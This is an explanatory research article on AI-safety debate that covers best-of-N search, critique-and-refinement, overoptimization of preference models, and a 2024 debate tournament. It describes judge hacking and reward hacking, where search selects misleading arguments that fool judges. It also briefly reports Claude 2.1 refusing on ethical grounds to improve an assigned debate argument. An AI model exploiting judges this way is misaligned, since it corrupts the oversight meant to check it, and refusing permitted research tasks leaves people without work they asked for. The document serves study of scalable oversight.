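# Best-of-N sampling and inference-time search in language-model debate: effects on judge accuracy and on finding refutations

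## Debate, refutation and search: what the experiments test

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers are too hard for people to check directly. Two copies of a system argue over a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge picks a winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's lies, which helps the judge check their answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Language models could not sustain an argument at the time, and for some years afterwards researchers mostly tested debate with human debaters.

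By 2024 language models argued well enough to serve as the debaters. Several research groups then made them better at winning, mostly without training them. They had a model write many arguments and kept the one that a second model, standing in for the judge, rated most convincing. In some of these experiments judges picked the right answer more often. That could mean the debaters had become better at catching lies, which is what the debate proposal needs, but judges' accuracy can also rise for other reasons.

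### The game and its claim about honesty

In a debate, both debaters see the question and each states an answer, though they may give the same one. They take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole debate and names one winner, so the game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues suggested telling a human judge to reward whoever said the most useful true thing.

In the running example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement attacks the one before it, so the judge only has to follow that single line of argument to its end, without hearing every consideration for and against each place.

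The argument that debate rewards honesty rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. Where it is true, opening with a lie is a bad strategy because the opponent can easily win by refuting it. Irving and colleagues hope that at every Nash equilibrium (where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

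They support the hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Replace the human judge with a quick checking procedure H that answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins on question q if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is some statement x that the judge still accepts after every possible reply y from Bob. Longer debates add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". With perfect play and enough rounds, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, even though the judge only does quick checks. One of their examples is counting the primes below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least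 one half is also wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice and Bob repeat this on the half he chose until one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

Bob wins that game because he always knows which half is wrong. The "for every" in the formula also assumes that if a refuting reply exists, Bob makes it. A language model writes one reply, which may not be the right one. The search experiments test whether the honest side finds the refutation.

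Irving and colleagues wrote that no practical system plays optimally, so what matters is play that comes close. They hoped that debaters near the optimum would sometimes miss arguments but would not try to mislead, though they called this hope "far from a solid argument". Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only for debaters that have converged in training, which untrained debaters have not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) read the debates that human judges got wrong and often found that the honest debater had failed to quote a line in the source text that disproved the false debater's claim.

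A refutation is an argument or piece of evidence that shows a false answer to be false and that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the debaters revealed in turn. The programs had no debate training and chose their pixels by searching through thousands of possible continuations per move. The judge's accuracy was 59.4% on random pixels and 88.9% on pixels chosen by the debaters. The lies that still succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only the bright pixels of the digit itself. To disprove an 8, an honest debater would want to show a dark spot where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules kept that evidence from the judge no matter how much the debater searched.

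### Best-of-N and critique-and-refinement

In the main experiments of Khan and colleagues, the debaters read a short science-fiction story and the judge does not. This information asymmetry stands in for the gap in ability between a strong AI system and its human supervisor. Debaters may quote the story, a program marks the quotations that match the text, and the judge is instructed to trust only those. The researchers also assign the answers, so one debater always has to defend a false one, whereas in the original game both debaters choose their answers and neither has to lie.

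Here is an invented case of the same kind. The question is why a farmer called Hobbs sold his mule. The true answer is that he had a doctor to pay, and the false one is that the mule had gone lame. The model defending the true answer writes three candidate arguments:

- a confident paragraph about a father's sacrifice, with no quotation;
- a paragraph that quotes "Hobbs counted the notes out on the doctor's table";
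- a paragraph that quotes "The mule took the hill at a trot, as it did every market day".

Only the paragraph with the trotting mule refutes the false answer, because lame mules don't trot uphill. The judge can see that the quotation is genuine. The line about the doctor's table supports the true answer but doesn't rule out the false one, since a man might sell a lame mule and pay a doctor on the same day.

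Best-of-N sampling means drawing N candidate arguments and keeping the one that a scoring model rates highest. In the example N is 3, and N = 1 means no search. The scoring model, or preference model, usually gets much the same prompt as the judge and, like the judge, hasn't read the story. Its score is the probability it gives to the debater's answer after reading the candidate. If it gives the sacrifice paragraph 0.84, the doctor's table 0.90 and the trotting mule 0.95, the trotting mule refutation goes into the debate. If the sacrifice paragraph scores highest instead, search discards a refutation that the debater had already written. So best-of-N gets a refutation into the debate for the honest side only if the refutation is among the samples and the preference model scores it highest.

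Real scores can be close together. Khan and colleagues print two candidate arguments for one answer about a con man in a story. The preference model's scores correspond to probabilities of about 99.98% and 95%, and search kept the higher-scoring argument. The model scored each argument alongside a stock opponent line that only asserted that the opponent's answer was best, so the scores don't measure how either argument would fare against a real reply.

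Critique-and-refinement revises a draft argument. Suppose the draft is the paragraph about the doctor's table. A critic model that has read the story writes several criticisms. One might be that the prose is loose, and another that the draft doesn't address the claim about lameness, which the trotting line would answer. A preference model picks the criticism it rates most helpful, and the debater uses it to rewrite the draft. Best-of-N can only choose among arguments the debater has already written, whereas critique-and-refinement can add a missing refutation if the critic finds it.

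Researchers use search in place of training because it takes fewer resources and needs no change to the model. They can vary N in an afternoon and use the results as a rough preview of what training might do.

### Win rate, judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

Win rate is how often the judge picks a given debater's answer. Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so one could optimise it even on questions nobody can answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues have each debater argue both sides of every question and average the two results. They call the debater with the higher average more persuasive. From many such matches they compute Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 200-point lead means an expected win rate of about 76%. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) similarly measures the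 skill of trained debaters by their win rate against versions of the model saved at other points in training.

Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the correct answer after reading the debate. Measuring it requires an answer key. Khan and colleagues measure accuracy in self-play, where copies of the same model argue opposite sides, so that neither answer gets a stronger debater.

The two numbers can part ways, and a little arithmetic makes it plain why. Take a debater that argues both sides of every question against a fixed opponent. Let T be the share of debates it wins when its answer is true and F the share it wins when its answer is false. The judge is right whenever the debater wins with the truth or loses with a falsehood, so over both sets of debates

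win rate = (T + F) / 2

judge accuracy = (T + 1 − F) / 2 = 1/2 + (T − F) / 2

A debater's overall win rate depends on the sum of T and F, the rates at which it wins when arguing the true and the false answer, while judge accuracy depends on their difference. For example, a debater without search might win 70% of debates with the true answer and 30% with the false one, which gives a 50% win rate and 70% judge accuracy. If search raises those figures to 75% and 55%, the win rate rises to 65% but judge accuracy falls to 60%. If the opponent started out equal to the debater and then uses the same search, judge accuracy under the Elo formula falls to about 51%, which is close to chance.

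Khan and colleagues measure the correct side's advantage in Elo points, as a model's rating when it defends true answers minus its rating when it defends false ones. Search helps the judge only to the extent that it widens this gap.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published its first debate experiments in 2026, has one model (the proposer) write a program, a puzzle solution or a formal proof, and another (the critic) attack it before the judge rules on whether it is correct. Open-ended tasks like these need one more measure, proposer accuracy, which is how often the solution the proposer ends up offering is correct. Proposer accuracy can rise while the judge stays poor. For example, a judge might accept nearly every program but be slightly more confident about the correct ones. Its verdicts would be almost worthless, yet keeping the program it scores highest out of ten would yield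 a correct one more often than taking the first. If the judge instead favors programs with tidy comments, the same procedure selects tidy programs, correct or not. Win rate then rises while proposer accuracy stalls or falls, which is called judge hacking. Arcadia Alignment saw this on programming problems when it searched against a judge with no critic present.

### Three things search might do

The three candidate paragraphs about the mule correspond to three accounts of what search does for a debater, and these accounts lead to different expectations. Search may find refutations, it may find better support for the true answer without refuting the false one, or it may only find wording that makes either answer sound better.

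| If search mostly finds... | Correct side's advantage | Judge accuracy | Content of the chosen arguments | Judges not used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refutations | grows | rises | evidence that contradicts the false answer, more often as N grows | the gain carries over to any judge able to check the evidence |
| better support for the true answer | grows, then levels off | rises, then levels off | more and better evidence for the debater's own answer, little against the other | the gain mostly carries over, less so to judges who give evidence little weight |
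| more convincing wording for either side | stays flat, or shrinks if the false side has more room to improve | stays flat or falls | longer, smoother or more confident prose around the same evidence | win rate carries over only to judges with similar tastes, and accuracy gains nothing |

Refutations favour the honest side because only a false answer can be genuinely refuted. However many samples it draws, a debater defending the false answer will find at best a misleading quotation against the true one. Support is a matter of degree, and the true answer usually has more of it in the story. But Khan and colleagues deliberately use the most tempting wrong answer to each question, and a story of several thousand words contains many lines that seem to support that answer. As N grows, both sides find better quotations, and the judge has to weigh two plausible sets of evidence. On hard questions,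 where a false answer can look as well supported as the true one, the judge needs a refutation to tell them apart. So it matters which account is right even when two of them imply higher judge accuracy.

The original debate proposal already raised the worry about wording. Irving and colleagues admitted that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive, but they answered that the opponent is there to point out flaws. They also expected a losing debater to gamble, since a binary verdict rewards it for any move that increases the variance of the outcome, whether a subtle true argument or a misleading one. Best-of-N is somewhat similar, because it keeps whichever sample scored highest on the judge's scale.

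Judge accuracy and the correct side's advantage can therefore be evidence against the wording account, but distinguishing refutations from better support requires reading the arguments. Transfer to new judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges favoured longer arguments, even when these were of lower quality, so padding would also persuade a new judge that shares this bias.

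A fall in judge accuracy under best-of-N is hard to interpret, because the false side may simply have stopped conceding. Models trained to be honest sometimes concede when a researcher assigns them the false answer, which makes the judge's decision easy. Accuracy without search therefore overstates how well the debate itself helps the judge. Best-of-N tends to discard the conceding drafts because the preference model gives them low scores.

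## What best-of-N sampling can and cannot find

A refutation gets into the debate only if at least one draft contains it and the preference model picks that draft. The probabilities in the debate examples below are invented for illustration.

### Writing a refutation

Suppose each draft has a probability p of containing a refutation, independently of the other drafts. One draft misses with probability 1 − p and all N drafts miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one contains a refutation is

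1 − (1 − p)^N

If each draft independently has probability p of containing the refutation, the chance that at least one of sixteen drafts contains it is 81% for p = 0.1, 15% for p = 0.01 and 1.6% for p = 0.001. When p is small, the chance is roughly N times p, so doubling the drafts roughly doubles it until success becomes likely. A 95% chance takes about 3/p drafts, which is 30 at p = 0.1 and 3,000 at p = 0.001. If the debater misses the line about the trotting mule every time it reads the story, p is zero and no N will help. Arcadia Alignment describes a programming problem close to this case, where even the strongest critique in the pool contained no working counterexample.

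The same formula gives the false side's chance of coming across the most misleading line in the story.

An average value of p can badly overstate what sampling will find, because questions differ in difficulty. If a debater writes the refutation in 20% of drafts on half of its questions and never on the other half, its average p is 0.1. Sixteen drafts would find a refutation on 81% of questions if all were equally hard, but this debater finds one on only 49%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured the same effect on maths problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved the average problem on 27% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates for each problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains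 that the chance of repeated failure on any one problem shrinks exponentially, but the average improves much more slowly because many problems have success rates close to zero.

Switching to a different debater may not help much on the hard questions either. Iyengar found that a second model, Gemma-7B, failed on mostly the same problems as Llama.

### Picking the refutation

Now suppose that the preference model scores some misleading argument above the refutation, and that the debater writes this misleading argument with probability q per draft. In the mule example it could be the paragraph about a father's sacrifice. If no draft contains both arguments, search picks the refutation with probability

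(1 − q)^N − (1 − p − q)^N

The first term is the chance that no draft contains the misleading argument. The second removes the cases where no draft contains the refutation either. The table uses p = 0.1 and q = 0.05. It also adds the case where the preference model gives the two arguments the same score and search breaks the tie at random.

| N | At least one draft contains the refutation | Search picks it, if the two arguments tie | Search picks it, if the misleading argument scores higher |
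|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 32% | 29% |
| 16 | 81% | 62% | 37% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 67% | 4% |

The last column peaks at 40% with ten drafts and then falls. By sixty-four drafts the debater has almost certainly written a refutation, but it has almost certainly written the misleading argument too, so search almost always discards the refutation. More search can therefore first help and then hurt, even when the debater and the preference model stay the same.

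The honest debater may still win when best-of-N sampling discards its refutation, since the judge tends to favor arguments that the preference model scores highly. But the dishonest debater can write a moving paragraph just as easily, and the judge doesn't see the one argument that only the honest side could make.

The rarer the misleading argument, the later the decline begins. If q is 0.001 instead of 0.05, the chance of picking the refutation peaks at 95% at about 44 drafts and is still 37% at a thousand. An experiment that stopped at sixteen drafts would show only improvement.

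Iyengar proves a general version of this result for any system that keeps the top-scoring candidate. As N grows, the probability that the chosen candidate is correct approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the very highest scores. A preference model can therefore distinguish well between ordinary arguments but still select poorly at large N.

Something similar happens with code. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew up to 200 programs per task, kept one that passed a limited set of tests, and checked it against a much larger set. They gave a point for a correct program and subtracted between zero and eight points for a wrong one that had passed the limited tests. With a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though the scoring ignored the compute used. Tasks that need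 many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard tasks a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If debate behaves the same way, search is most likely to select something misleading on the questions with the rarest refutations.

Polling more judges isn't a dependable fix. On one maths benchmark, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote among such judges can make selection worse, because it accepts their shared mistakes more reliably. It is unclear how far these results on maths answers apply to arguments, but a fluent argument that fools one model judge will plausibly fool similar models.

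### How far search moves the model

Researchers often want a measure of how much search they applied that doesn't depend on the task, and they usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Here it measures how much the probability distribution of arguments chosen by best-of-N differs from that of arguments the model writes unaided. It is the average, over the chosen arguments, of the logarithm of the ratio between an argument's probability under best-of-N and its probability under the plain model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

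The calculation is simple if no two arguments have the same score. Give each argument a percentile u by score, with u = 1 for the best. Best-of-N makes an argument at percentile u more common by a factor of N × u^(N − 1). At N = 16 the very best arguments become sixteen times as common, while a median argument becomes about 2,000 times rarer. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen arguments gives

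KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 1.84 nats at N = 16 and 3.17 at N = 64. The largest factor is N, so best-of-N can't make any argument more than N times as likely as it was. That is why sixteen samples turn a 0.1% refutation into a 1.6% refutation at best.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and a scorer that prefers 1. As N grows, best-of-N answers 1 nearly every time, so the true distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing. The formula is close when scores don't tie and the model seldom produces the same output twice. Debaters rarely write the same paragraph twice, so ties are the likelier problem in debate. Partly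 for this reason, Arcadia Alignment took scores from the probability its judge put on a single word. If the team had sampled a reasoning judge five times per candidate, many candidates would have tied at five wins out of five.

Beirami and colleagues also show that, on the scorer's own ratings, best-of-N beats a single sample at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94% at N = 16. This is because each of the N + 1 samples is equally likely to score highest, and best-of-N draws N of them. A scorer that assigned random numbers would produce the same 94%, so a large gain on the preference model's own scores is not evidence that search found anything true.

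Experimenters rarely draw fresh samples for every value of N. They draw one pool of K candidates, score them all, and calculate what best-of-n would have picked. Rank the candidates from r = 1 for the lowest score to r = K for the highest. If best-of-n draws n times from the pool, with replacement, it picks the candidate at rank r with probability

(r/K)^n − ((r − 1)/K)^n

The first term is the chance that every draw lands on rank r or lower, and the second is the chance that every draw lands strictly lower. The formula for p and q above has the same form. With K = 50 and n = 10, best-of-n picks the top candidate 18% of the time and one of the top five 65% of the time. At n = 50 it picks the top candidate 64% of the time, so the measured accuracy depends heavily on whether that candidate is right.

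Arcadia Alignment uses this formula to search over proposals and critiques together. The shortcut takes little compute, but it can't find a refutation that isn't in the pool. If p is 0.01, a pool of 50 contains no refutation 61% of the time, and the calculated curve will then miss the refutation at every n.

### Overoptimization

In the p and q example, the preference model makes one specific mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied scoring models that are imperfect in a more ordinary way, because they learned preferences from limited data. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer. They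 then used either best-of-n or reinforcement learning to raise the proxy scores of a GPT-3 model's answers to everyday prompts. In a debate experiment, the preference model is the proxy, and the answer key replaces the gold model.

As optimization increased, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the fitted curves for the gold score R were

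best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α describes how much the model gains from optimization at first, and β how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. The reinforcement-learning curve bends more gently because log d grows more slowly than d. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their curves turned down later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then used it to predict a run up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The prediction held up well.

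One of their printed examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 30, search selected an answer about something used for stirring liquid. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it selected an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Search had found the right answer and then replaced it with a worse one that had a higher proxy score, much as in the last column of the table above. At n = 30,000, it selected a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, and the gold model evidently misjudges some riddles too.

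Gao and colleagues considered several reasons for the fall in gold score. Random noise in the proxy isn't enough to explain it. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any gain in proxy score is real, so the gold score still rises. They attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is true over the usual range, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

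Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods. An N of 16 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular amount of training. The methods look more similar when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold score. Arcadia Alignment relies on this similarity when it suggests that the slope of accuracy against win rate under search may carry over to trained debaters more than the highest accuracy reached.

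Gao and colleagues thought these GPT-3 models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and expected that the curves might break down for models that could. In their tests, a larger model answering the prompts did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one, but they compared only two sizes. The experiment also had no opponent to correct false claims, as a debater could by telling the judge that a tornado doesn't hold water.

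### What later work changed

The same rise and fall appears in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The quadratic in d that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n fitted about as well, so the curve's exact form matters less than the fact that it bends. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same problem in models that control robots, where selection increasingly favours actions whose scores are too high as N grows.

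Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They also worked out how much gain the training data can support. In their model the best achievable improvement grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL distance and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The early rise with √K, which Gao and colleagues had found by fitting, now has a theoretical basis. The new part is the cap: once K passes roughly log M, further search has nothing reliable left to select on. Since the logarithm grows slowly, raising the cap takes a great deal more data. The same form fitted best-of-N and an idealised version of reinforcement learning. For their smallest proxy, √log M fitted barely better than log M, so the cap is on firmer ground than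 its exact shape. It is hard to say where the cap lies for debate, because the preference model there is usually a prompted judge that nobody trained on a known number of comparisons.

Other researchers have tried to find the peak or move it to a larger number of samples. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a hacking threshold, the number of samples at which the true score stops rising, and gives an equation for it. For the example with p = 0.1 and q = 0.05, the equation gives about ten samples, which matches the earlier peak. Solving the equation requires knowing the true quality of arguments at each score, which in a debate means having an answer key for at least some of the questions.

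One remedy is to choose among the answers at random, favouring high scores, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. In the robot experiments, with N = 75, this helped modestly, and no single strength of bias was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual answers, and reports that performance kept improving as N grew, whereas with ordinary best-of-N it rose and then fell. In a debate, that penalty might help, but it might also count against good refutations, which can be unusual arguments.

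### What experiments have to supply

The formulas require measured values of p, q and the judge's ranking of the two arguments. For a capable debater reading a short story, p could be 0.5 or 0.005, and these values require very different amounts of search. Reading the drafts that search discards would give an estimate of p. By the 3/p rule, if 300 drafts contain no refutation, p is probably below 1%.

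Khan and colleagues found honest debaters who had failed to quote the line that disproved the false answer. Final transcripts don't show whether these debaters never wrote the line or search dropped it. More samples could help if they never wrote it, but would make things worse if search dropped it, in which case the preference model needs fixing.

Judge accuracy also depends on what the false side finds with the same N, and one side may find good evidence more easily than the other. A story might contain one line that refutes the false answer and a dozen that seem to support it. The false side then reaches its best argument after a few drafts, while the honest side is still improving at N = 16 or beyond, so accuracy could dip at small N and recover later. If a dozen lines refute the false answer and only one seems to support it, accuracy could rise early and then fall.

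## The 2024 tournament on reading-comprehension questions, with model judges

Khan and colleagues measured how win rates and judge accuracy changed as debaters drew more drafts, up to 32 per argument. They did not estimate p, the chance that a draft contains a refutation. They ran the experiments in December 2023 and January 2024 with models from 2023, and later experiments have used stronger ones.

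### The questions and the debate format

The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions on long texts. Crowdworkers wrote each question after reading the whole text. Other workers then answered it, some with unlimited time and some after only 45 seconds with the text. From the questions about science-fiction stories, Khan and colleagues kept those that all of the untimed workers but fewer than half of the timed workers answered correctly. The stories have a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). QuALITY offers four answers per question, and the researchers kept only the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

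The researchers chose hidden stories after debate had failed in other set-ups. When the debaters and the judge were all GPT-4 and had the same information, debate gave lower accuracy than simpler ways of prompting GPT-4 on nine of ten benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A Claude 2 judge also did no better after reading a debate between GPT-4 debaters. When the story is hidden, the judge has to rely on the debaters, and the debater defending the wrong answer concedes less often because it can quote lines from the story. The researchers therefore picked a task that suits debate, and the results may not carry over to tasks without a hidden text.

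A debate lasts three rounds. In each round, the debaters write at the same time, without seeing each other's new argument. They are told to present an opening case in round one, criticise the opponent in round two and give a rebuttal in round three. Each debater first writes private notes, including a list of possible quotations, and the judge sees only the argument that follows. The software rejects arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150, because model judges favour length. Model judges also tend to favour the answer in a particular position, so the judge reads every debate twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

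### How search picked each argument

In every round, best-of-N ran as follows:

1. The debater writes N drafts. The software requests three times as many, so that enough remain after it applies the word limits.
2. A program marks the quotations as verified or unverified.
3. The software adds the draft to the transcript of the earlier rounds and fills the opponent's turn with a placeholder: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
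4. GPT-4-Turbo, the preference model, has to reply with the single letter A or B. The draft's score is the logarithm of the probability that GPT-4-Turbo gives to the debater's letter.
5. The draft with the highest score goes into the debate.

The judge and the preference model can disagree about an argument even when both are GPT-4-Turbo, because the judge reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, while the preference model has to answer immediately.

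Because the debaters write simultaneously, the preference model scores each draft with a placeholder in place of the opponent's real argument for that round, so search can't select a draft for answering that argument. In round one, the model's input contains a case for one answer and nothing for the other. A draft with the trotting mule could still score well, but evidence against lameness adds less than it would after the opponent had argued that the mule was lame.

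In rounds two and three, the transcript includes the opponent's earlier arguments, and a draft that rebuts them can earn a higher score. Neither debater can answer anything that first appears in round three, so if the false side introduces its most misleading quotation then, the judge sees it unchallenged, however many drafts the honest debater writes.

Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six, with GPT-4-Turbo debaters at N = 16. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. Accuracy stayed high with GPT-4-Turbo as judge but fell clearly after round two with GPT-3.5-Turbo. If search helped mainly through rebuttals, accuracy should have kept rising once the debaters could reply to each other, but it didn't.

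The preference model's scores seem to be better evidence that rebuttal helps. From round to round, the probability it gave to the incorrect debater's answer fell and that of the correct debater's answer rose. But some of this shift would happen without good rebuttals. Each round-one draft faces no opposing argument, so even a false case looks strong, and it looks weaker once the transcript contains any real evidence for the other side.

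Critique-and-refinement runs this selection twice, once on the first drafts and once on an equal number of rewrites. In between, a second prompt asks GPT-4-Turbo whether each critique is helpful, yes or no, and the debater gets the critique with the highest probability of "yes". With A drafts and C critiques, each argument costs

2A + C

calls to the model that writes the drafts and critiques. Best-of-4 with eight critiques costs 16 calls, the same as best-of-16. A single draft with sixteen critiques costs 18.

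A fair criticism of a false argument may be impossible to answer, and debaters on the false side conceded more often after receiving one from the critic. The researchers had to tell the debater not to concede and to ignore criticism that would undermine its case. Claude 2.1 sometimes refused on ethical grounds to improve its argument, and the software then kept the original.

### Twenty debaters and two ratings each

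The tournament had twenty debaters: seven versions each of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3. Versions of the same model differed in their search settings. Matching every debater with every other would take 190 matches, so Khan and colleagues used the Swiss system from chess, in which each round pairs debaters that have similar scores and haven't met before. They stopped after four rounds (40 matches) to save money. Each match covered 291 questions, and both debaters argued both sides of every question. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.

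From the win rates the researchers calculated an overall Elo rating for each debater, and two more that depend on which answer the debater defends. Call debater 1's rating with correct answers C₁ and debater 2's rating with incorrect answers I₂. When debater 1 defends the correct answer against debater 2, its expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^((I₂ − C₁)/400))

Debaters had higher ratings when they defended correct answers, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The researchers then had copies of each debater argue against each other on 400 other questions, and judge accuracy also rose strongly with overall rating. In self-play, the judge is right exactly when the copy defending the correct answer wins, so accuracy is another measure of the correct side's advantage. The accuracy result therefore repeats the first finding on new questions, which is valuable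 because the overall ratings were computed from different questions and without an answer key.

Concessions probably make the trend look weaker than it is, because they inflate accuracy in debates without search. Accuracy rose with persuasiveness anyway.

The best-known numbers come from a separate comparison that used GPT-4-Turbo as debater, judge and preference model, with N = 16. The judge picked the correct answer 76% of the time. Without the story or a debate, GPT-4-Turbo was correct 48% of the time, about the same as guessing between two answers, and with the full story it was correct 92.5% of the time. Khan and colleagues calculate that debate closed about 60% of the gap between those two conditions. The debaters used only prompts and search, with no debate training, although Quanta Magazine reported the 76% as a result for models specially trained in persuasion.

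The 48% figure is for no debate and the 76% figure is for a searched debate, so the gap between them doesn't measure what search contributes. With debaters still at N = 16, judge accuracy was much higher when they could present only quotations than when they could also write their own prose, and lowest when they could write prose without quotations. On this task, the honest debater's advantage came from the evidence, and free prose mostly helped the debater with the false answer.

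### Changing the model and raising N

The twenty debaters differ in both their base model and how much they search, so a trend across all of them mixes the two effects. The individual matches make it possible to separate these effects roughly. The table gives the win rate of the debater in the first column, as judged by each of three models from the same transcripts. A match of this size has a sampling error of about two percentage points.

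| Debater and opponent | GPT-4-Turbo judge | Claude 2.1 judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, N = 16 against N = 1 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| Claude 2.1, N = 4 against N = 1 | 59.9% | 58.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude 2.1, N = 16 against N = 4 | 55.6% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, N = 16 against N = 4 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, N = 32 against N = 16 | 49.5% | 49.1% | 50.3% |
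| GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 2.1, both N = 1 | 58.2% | 60.7% | 57.8% |
| Claude 2.1, N = 1, against GPT-3.5-Turbo, N = 16 | 57.7% | 50.3% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 critiques against N = 1 | 50.4% | 50.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-8 against best-of-4 with 8 critiques | 57.3% | 53.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 against 16 critiques | 57.0% | 54.7% | 47.9% |

The Elo formula converts these win rates into point differences, which can be added across matches that share a debater. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, going from N = 1 to N = 16 raised ratings by about 215 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 110 for Claude 2.1 and 70 for GPT-4-Turbo. Without search, Claude 2.1 was about 270 points ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and GPT-4-Turbo was about 60 ahead of Claude 2.1. These figures are rough because each win rate has its own sampling error.

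Khan and colleagues conclude that the base model is the strongest indicator of persuasiveness. That holds for the large gap between GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1, which GPT-3.5-Turbo didn't quite close with sixteen drafts under the GPT-4-Turbo judge. The gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo was small enough for search to close. Claude 2.1 finished above single-draft GPT-4-Turbo when it used four drafts, and fourth of the twenty when it used sixteen.

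Most of the spread in ratings, and so probably much of the correlation between rating and accuracy, comes from differences between the base models. GPT-4-Turbo may produce more informative debates than GPT-3.5-Turbo because it understands the story better and quotes it more accurately. Isolating the effect of search on accuracy requires comparing a model with itself. In a separate plot of best-of-N results for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, accuracy still rose with win rate. This is better evidence that search improves accuracy, although the plot still pools two models and leaves out GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model whose win rate gained most.

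Another, smaller confound is temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's output is. The debaters sampled at a temperature of 0.4 when N was 1, 0.8 when N was between 2 and 16, and 1.0 when N was 32. Part of the difference between N = 1 and N = 4 could therefore come from less cautious, more varied writing at the higher temperature.

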